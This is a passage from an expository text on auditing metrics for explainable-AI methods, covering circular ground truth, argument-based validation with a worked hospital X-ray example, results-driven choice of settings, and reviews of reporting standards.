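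We can't test the law if we work out the child's weight from the seesaw itself. If the board balances with the adult at 1 m and the child at 2 m, we would calculate 60 × 1 / 2 = 30 kg and report that the law holds. It would seem to hold whatever the child weighed.

Schamoni and colleagues found similar circular reasoning in medical AI models trained to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. Since the records rarely contain a precise diagnosis, some researchers created the labels with a rule. One stage, for example, required at least two abnormal results among heart rate, temperature, breathing rate and white blood cell count. The researchers then gave the model the same measurements as inputs, so its accuracy partly showed that it had recovered the rule.

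As an alternative, Schamoni and colleagues asked senior doctors in an intensive care unit to judge each patient every day, without strictly following the guidelines. Pairs of doctors agreed closely on which patients had sepsis (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94), but their judgements agreed only weakly with rule-based labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.34). The doctors' labels avoid the circularity because they do not presuppose the rule. They are not completely independent of it, since doctors also look at heart rates and blood tests, and the doctors' close agreement shows that their labels are reliable, not that they are valid.

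For explanation metrics, the condition rules out any ground truth that already assumes removal measures importance. If a removal metric matches such a ground truth, this shows only that the metric was calculated correctly. The weights of a handmade network don't depend on that assumption, though the tester still has to specify what the explanation implies about them.

### Turning a framework on itself

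An evaluation framework contains criteria for good measurement, and many of them apply to the framework too. A good metric gives better explanations higher scores, so a good framework should give better metrics higher scores. Diagnosticity in its original form fails this test. In the earlier example, a metric with ties on 85% of pairs had a diagnosticity of 12%. Replacing its scores with random decimal numbers, which almost never tie, raises its diagnosticity to 50%, even though this destroys all the information in the metric.

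If a framework fails one of its own criteria, something needs to change, even if we have no reason to trust the framework's verdict on itself. The framework either violates a sound criterion, assuming we applied it correctly, or contains an unsound one. The failure alone does not show what to change. If the framework passes, it may still be inadequate, and may have passed because of that inadequacy.

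The objection does have force when a criterion was never meant for frameworks. Comprehensiveness, for instance, measures what happens when we remove part of a model's input, and a framework has no such input. Failing a test that does not apply is no fault. The criteria that carry over most easily are general ones:

| Criterion for metrics | The same criterion for a framework | What a pass can hide |
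|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs give similar scores | New samples of test cases give similar verdicts on metrics | A framework that approves everything is perfectly consistent |
| Severe damage changes the score | A metric with scrambled scores gets a worse verdict | The framework may detect only gross faults |
| The metric does not share the explanation method's assumptions | The framework's tests do not share the metric's assumptions | The list of assumptions may be incomplete |
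| Better explanations score higher | Better metrics get better verdicts | The known cases may be too easy |

A framework can fail any of these tests, so passing one is some evidence that it is adequate. The less likely an inadequate framework is to pass, the stronger that evidence is. MetaQuantus's average score, for example, fails the second test because it ranked a dummy metric that always returns the same scores above Faithfulness Correlation. Each test also relies on knowledge from outside the framework. The tester knows that the scrambled metric is bad because they scrambled it.

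Counting each tie as half a success corrects the fault in diagnosticity. The original metric then gets 0.12 + 0.85 / 2 = 54.5%, which correctly places it above the random scores, still at 50%. But this only shows that the corrected version can tell a somewhat informative metric from noise. Chan and colleagues' comparisons with random attributions had the same weakness as tests of the metrics themselves. A harder test would start with a good metric, corrupt its scores on only a tenth of the pairs, and check whether the metric's diagnosticity falls.

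## Auditing an evaluation framework from start to finish

Each test of a metric checks one assumption behind its scores. An audit has to combine the results to judge whether the scores support a decision, such as which heatmaps a hospital should show its doctors. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, developed a procedure for this called argument-based validation. The auditor lists every inference from the score to the decision, states what each one assumes, and gathers evidence on each assumption.

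### From a score to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt the procedure to machine-learning benchmarks:

1. State the conclusion that someone wants to draw, and split it into separate inferences.
2. List the conditions under which each inference would be valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

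One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's examples is ImageNet, where the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. To call this progress in image classification, one must infer that the results hold for new images of the same kind, then for other benchmarks, and finally for the task in general. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that ImageNet is good evidence about which of two models is better, but poor evidence about how often either will be wrong elsewhere. A team choosing between two explanation methods may likewise need to know only which is better.

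Kane held that strong evidence for one inference does not make up for weak evidence for another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that inferences can each be sound and still not connect:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

where Warr(C) means that inference C has enough support for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing C₁ and then C₂. For example, one study might show that method A's heatmaps are more faithful than method B's, and another that doctors catch more errors with heatmaps than without. Both could be right, but they would not show that doctors catch more errors with A than with B.

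To find such gaps, Reynolds compares the end of each inference with the start of the next on five points: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Any mismatch needs its own evidence. The auditor then marks each inference as supported, defeated or unresolved, and does not combine these results into a single score.

### Evaluating evaluations of public programmes

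Evaluators of public programmes, such as reading schemes in schools, dealt with a similar problem much earlier, because a careless evaluation can lead to a good programme being closed. In 1969 the philosopher Michael Scriven coined the term "meta-evaluation" for the evaluation of evaluations. Daniel Stufflebeam, an evaluation researcher, later wrote a checklist for it with four headings: utility, feasibility, propriety and accuracy.

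The checklist covers the conduct of an evaluation as well as its measurements, so an undeclared conflict of interest counts against the evaluation even if the data are sound. Stufflebeam also advised failing any evaluation that did badly on any of a few essential standards, including valid information and justified conclusions, so low cost and clear writing could not make up for invalid data. An audit of explanation metrics needs the same rule.

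### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital uses a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. A vendor reports that heatmap method A is more faithful than method B and recommends deploying A. The evidence comes from a different network and 500 public X-rays. On the version of Pixel-Flipping that replaces patches, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.36, where lower is better.

The auditor first writes down the claim that replacing A's highest-ranked patches lowers the network's score faster than replacing B's, and that this happens because A better identifies what the network uses. The vendor's recommendation depends on six inferences.

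| Inference | Test | Result that breaks it | What one may still say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead is repeatable | Score the same heatmaps again | The order changes between runs | The metric cannot separate A and B |
| A leads on new images of the same kind | Confidence interval for the difference | The interval includes zero | A led on these 500 images |
| The lead does not depend on arbitrary settings | Use every reasonable setting, listed in advance | B leads under some of them | A leads under the settings named |
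| A better score means a more faithful heatmap | Dummy heatmaps, a changed network, planted features | Wrong heatmaps score better | The score falls faster in A's order |
| A also leads on the hospital's network and scans | Repeat the comparison there | B leads there | A is more faithful on the public network |
| More faithful heatmaps help doctors | Doctors judge cases, half with wrong outputs | They catch no more errors with A | A may still help engineers |

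Suppose repeated runs give the same order, and the difference of 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.30 across images. The 95% margin of error is then 1.96 × 0.30 / √500 = 0.026, so the interval runs from 0.024 to 0.076. The auditor marks the first two inferences as supported.

The auditor's list of settings has three replacements (noise, blur and black) and three patch sizes. A leads in all six combinations that use noise or blur, and B leads in the three that use black. Much of an X-ray is already black, so painting those areas black removes nothing. That would have been a good reason to leave black off the list at the start, but dropping it now would mean choosing settings by their results. The conclusion therefore has to specify that A leads with noise or blur.

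To test whether the score tracks faithfulness, the auditor first confirms that neither method is built on replacing patches. An edge detector that ignores the network scores worse than both methods, as it should. The auditor then trains a copy of the network on X-rays with random labels and a small mark that reveals the label. The auditor compares heatmaps that highlight this mark with heatmaps that highlight a spot of the same size elsewhere, and the metric scores the correct heatmap better in 96% of pairs. This supports the inference that the score tracks faithfulness for small, compact features. The auditor records that limit because pneumonia often appears as a diffuse cloudy area.

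With the hospital's own network and 200 of its scans, A's lead shrinks to 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.042. The interval, from −0.03 to 0.05, includes both zero and the vendor's original figure, so this inference is unresolved rather than defeated. Nobody has tested doctors, so the last inference is also unresolved.

The audit supports the claim that A ranks patches better than B on the public network when noise or blur replaces the patches, but not the conclusion that the hospital should deploy A. The hospital could skip the argument from faithfulness by comparing how doctors perform with A, with B and without heatmaps. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study takes the place of the benchmark instead of extending it. If doctors caught more errors with A, the hospital would have a good reason to deploy it, but not a reason to call it more faithful.

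### Which tests to run first and when to stop

Suppose testing the settings takes one day and has a 40% chance of showing that the argument fails, while a study with doctors takes 30 days and has a 50% chance. If one failure ends the audit, starting with the settings takes 1 + 0.6 × 30 = 19 days on average, while starting with the doctors takes 30 + 0.5 × 1 = 30.5 days. In general, if the tests fail independently, starting with the one that has the highest chance of failure per day of work takes the least time on average.

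An audit usually starts with writing down the claim and listing shared assumptions, since neither needs a computer. Tests with dummy heatmaps, repeated runs and alternative settings come next. Tests with planted features take longer because someone has to train a network, and studies with people come last. An auditor who has access to the hospital's network and scans should use them from the start, to avoid having to assume that results from public images also hold for the hospital's own.

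The audit can stop when an inference essential to the decision fails, or when no remaining result would change the decision. If the hospital regards a difference below 0.02 as unimportant, it needs a margin of error of about 0.02, which takes roughly (1.96 × 0.30 / 0.02)² ≈ 860 scans. After that, more scans are not worth collecting, even if the interval still includes zero.

The auditor should fix the sample size beforehand. If no difference exists, someone who tests for one at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will still find one about 14% of the time.

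### Settings chosen after seeing the results

Vendors and researchers can also choose the settings that make their method score best. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed this flexibility with 18 combinations of settings for a metric much like Pixel-Flipping. They varied the number of pixels replaced at each step, the replacement (two kinds of noise, or blur), and whether to normalise the attributions. They based these options on common choices in published work, so a reader would have no reason to suspect any of them.

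On handwritten digits, changing the replacement from uniform noise to blur moved layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from last place to first. The table gives the scores on 500 small chest X-rays; lower scores are better.

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common starting point | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
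| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method ranks first under the settings chosen for it. Saliency and KernelSHAP differ by only about 2% in the last two rows, which could be chance, but LRP clearly goes from first to last.

A win for the vendor's preferred method is much weaker evidence if the vendor can choose the setting after seeing the results. Suppose that the more faithful of two methods, A and B, wins under any one setting 70% of the time, and that results under different settings are independent. If the vendor fixes one setting in advance, a win for A is 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.3 times as likely if A is the better method as if B is. If the vendor tries five settings and reports the best one for A, A wins at least once with probability 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998 if it is better and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 if it is worse. The reported win is then only 1.2 times as likely if A is better,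 which makes it very weak evidence.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every acceptable setting and averaging the ranks. This leaves less room for selective choice of settings, but it takes much more computing, and someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. The average also depends on which other methods are in the comparison, and it gives poor settings the same weight as good ones.

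Their results show why an auditor needs the individual scores as well as the averages. Saliency had the best score in every comparison they published for ImageNet and for images of clothing, yet it had the worst average rank on both datasets. Either Saliency did poorly in most of the other settings, or the ranking is reversed, and an auditor can't tell which from the averages alone.

Settings are one means of manipulation. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) also lists tuning explanations to a metric and using adversarial inputs to make explanations look robust. A vendor can answer suspicion about its settings by publishing them, with reasons, before computing any scores, and then reporting the result for each one.

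### Missing criteria, mixed averages and self-testing

A framework can fail even if each of its metrics is valid, for example because it lacks a necessary criterion. An auditor can look for such gaps by trying to build a useless explanation that passes every metric. A rationale that contains the whole image scores well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so a framework with only those two metrics also needs a criterion for size.

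Averaging unlike metrics creates another problem, because the winner can depend on the scale. Suppose that two methods have these scores:

| | Faithfulness | Readability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Method B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A wins. But suppose that random explanations score 0.50 on faithfulness and 0 on readability. If we rescale each metric so that a random explanation gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, the faithfulness scores become 0.20 for A and 0.60 for B, and the averages become 0.55 and 0.60. Now B wins, although the explanations haven't changed. Dembinsky and colleagues found proposals to combine metrics with weighted sums and with harmonic means, but no consensus. Stufflebeam's approach is safer because it sets a minimum for faithfulness, rejects any method below it, and compares the rest on readability.

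Researchers who propose a metric may test only that metric. They should run the same test on established metrics and on deliberately bad ones, and preferably let someone else choose the test cases.

Evidence from AI benchmarks in general suggests that outside checks are rare and often find differences. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

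### How VXAI selected its metrics

Unifying VXAI, the 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues, is the obvious place to look for criteria that a framework has missed. They considered 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. Only six of these came from database searches, because researchers usually introduce a metric in a paper about a new explanation method. Manual searches found 39, and following references found the other 317.

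They assigned each of their 41 groups of metrics to one or more of seven qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Fidelity, their term for faithfulness, is measured directly by 18 groups, and efficiency by one. In published work, only two groups have been used on natural-language explanations. They last searched databases in January 2025, so newer metrics such as AXE are missing.

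Dembinsky and colleagues excluded four metrics as flawed or unrelated to any of the seven qualities:

- Alignment correlates a heatmap with the input image, so returning the image itself would score well.
- Explanatory Power measures how well word attributions help to classify documents, which mixes the quality of the model with that of the explanation.
- Feature Diversity counts how many different features a set of counterfactual explanations changes, and nobody has shown why more or fewer would be better.
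- Mutual Information rewards counterfactuals that change unrelated features, which can produce unrealistic cases when the features naturally vary together.

These are good reasons, but they rest on definitions rather than test results. Dembinsky and colleagues kept the model-parameter randomisation test as a measure of fidelity, although random noise can pass it. Their most cited group of metrics, with 119 references, compares explanations with a dataset's "ground truth", and they assign it to both plausibility and fidelity. For 69 of those references, the ground truth comes from human annotation, which they say usually measures plausibility. Anyone who picked a fidelity metric from the summary table alone could therefore choose one that measures agreement with people.

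The VXAI review did not validate its own scheme. Dembinsky and colleagues compared their seven qualities with earlier lists, but they ran no experiments on the metrics and left open how well each metric matches its assigned quality. In describing how they grouped the metrics, they also give no figure for how often two people would sort them the same way. By contrast, Reuel and colleagues measured agreement between two reviewers who independently coded 730 recommendations about evaluation, and found a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.865 for every category that took a single label. VXAI is therefore useful as a catalogue of candidate metrics, but a metric's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

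### Checklists, reporting schemes and standards

*Position*, the July 2026 paper on the foundations of explainability research, ends with a checklist of five things that papers should include: a precise definition of what the explanation should achieve, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that fits the stated goal, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. If that evaluation is impossible, an automatic metric validated for the task may replace it.

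Current practice falls well short of this. Among 617 papers on explainability from major machine-learning conferences, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study and 11% a formal definition of the goal. A language model extracted these figures and agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked, an error rate of about 12%, so the 11% figures could be quite inaccurate. In the researchers' survey of 34 people who had used explanation methods, 44.1% said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

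Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) covers AI benchmarks in general, not explanations in particular. Each card combines information about a benchmark, its runs and the models tested. Software extracts most of this information from existing sources. The card then shows whether the settings are complete enough to repeat a result, how much documentation exists, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with others. Validity is one item in the reporting framework, and no field is compulsory. A thoroughly documented metric that measures the wrong thing could therefore do well on all four indicators. The cards would still help an auditor spot unreported settings, since 96.5% of the reported results lacked at least one basic detail needed for reproduction.

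ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, the main current technical document on explainability from the international standards bodies, in September 2025. It describes methods for meeting the objectives of stakeholders, including AI evaluators and auditors. It covers the evaluation of a system's "explainability component" before deployment, and continuous validation and re-evaluation afterwards. Metrics may also need re-evaluation, because evidence about a metric on one version of a network may not apply after the developer retrains it.

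| Document | What it asks for by way of validation | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist in *Position* | Refutable claims, a matching faithfulness test, and a test with people or a proxy validated for the task | The authors, and peer reviewers if they adopt it |
| Evaluation Cards | A record of how the benchmark was designed and run, with validity as one optional item | Software checks the reporting, and nobody checks validity |
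| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Evaluation of the explainability component, repeated during use | The organisation or an auditor it hires, since ISO does not certify products |

Of the three schemes, the checklist comes closest to requiring validation of the metric itself, but only for metrics that stand in for studies with people. A paper could meet the checklist's faithfulness requirement with a removal metric that nobody had tested on known answers. None of the schemes provides an independent body to rerun the tests, so a hospital that wants one has to write it into the contract. The contract could require the vendor to hand over the heatmaps, code and list of settings, and to let the hospital's auditor choose the scans.
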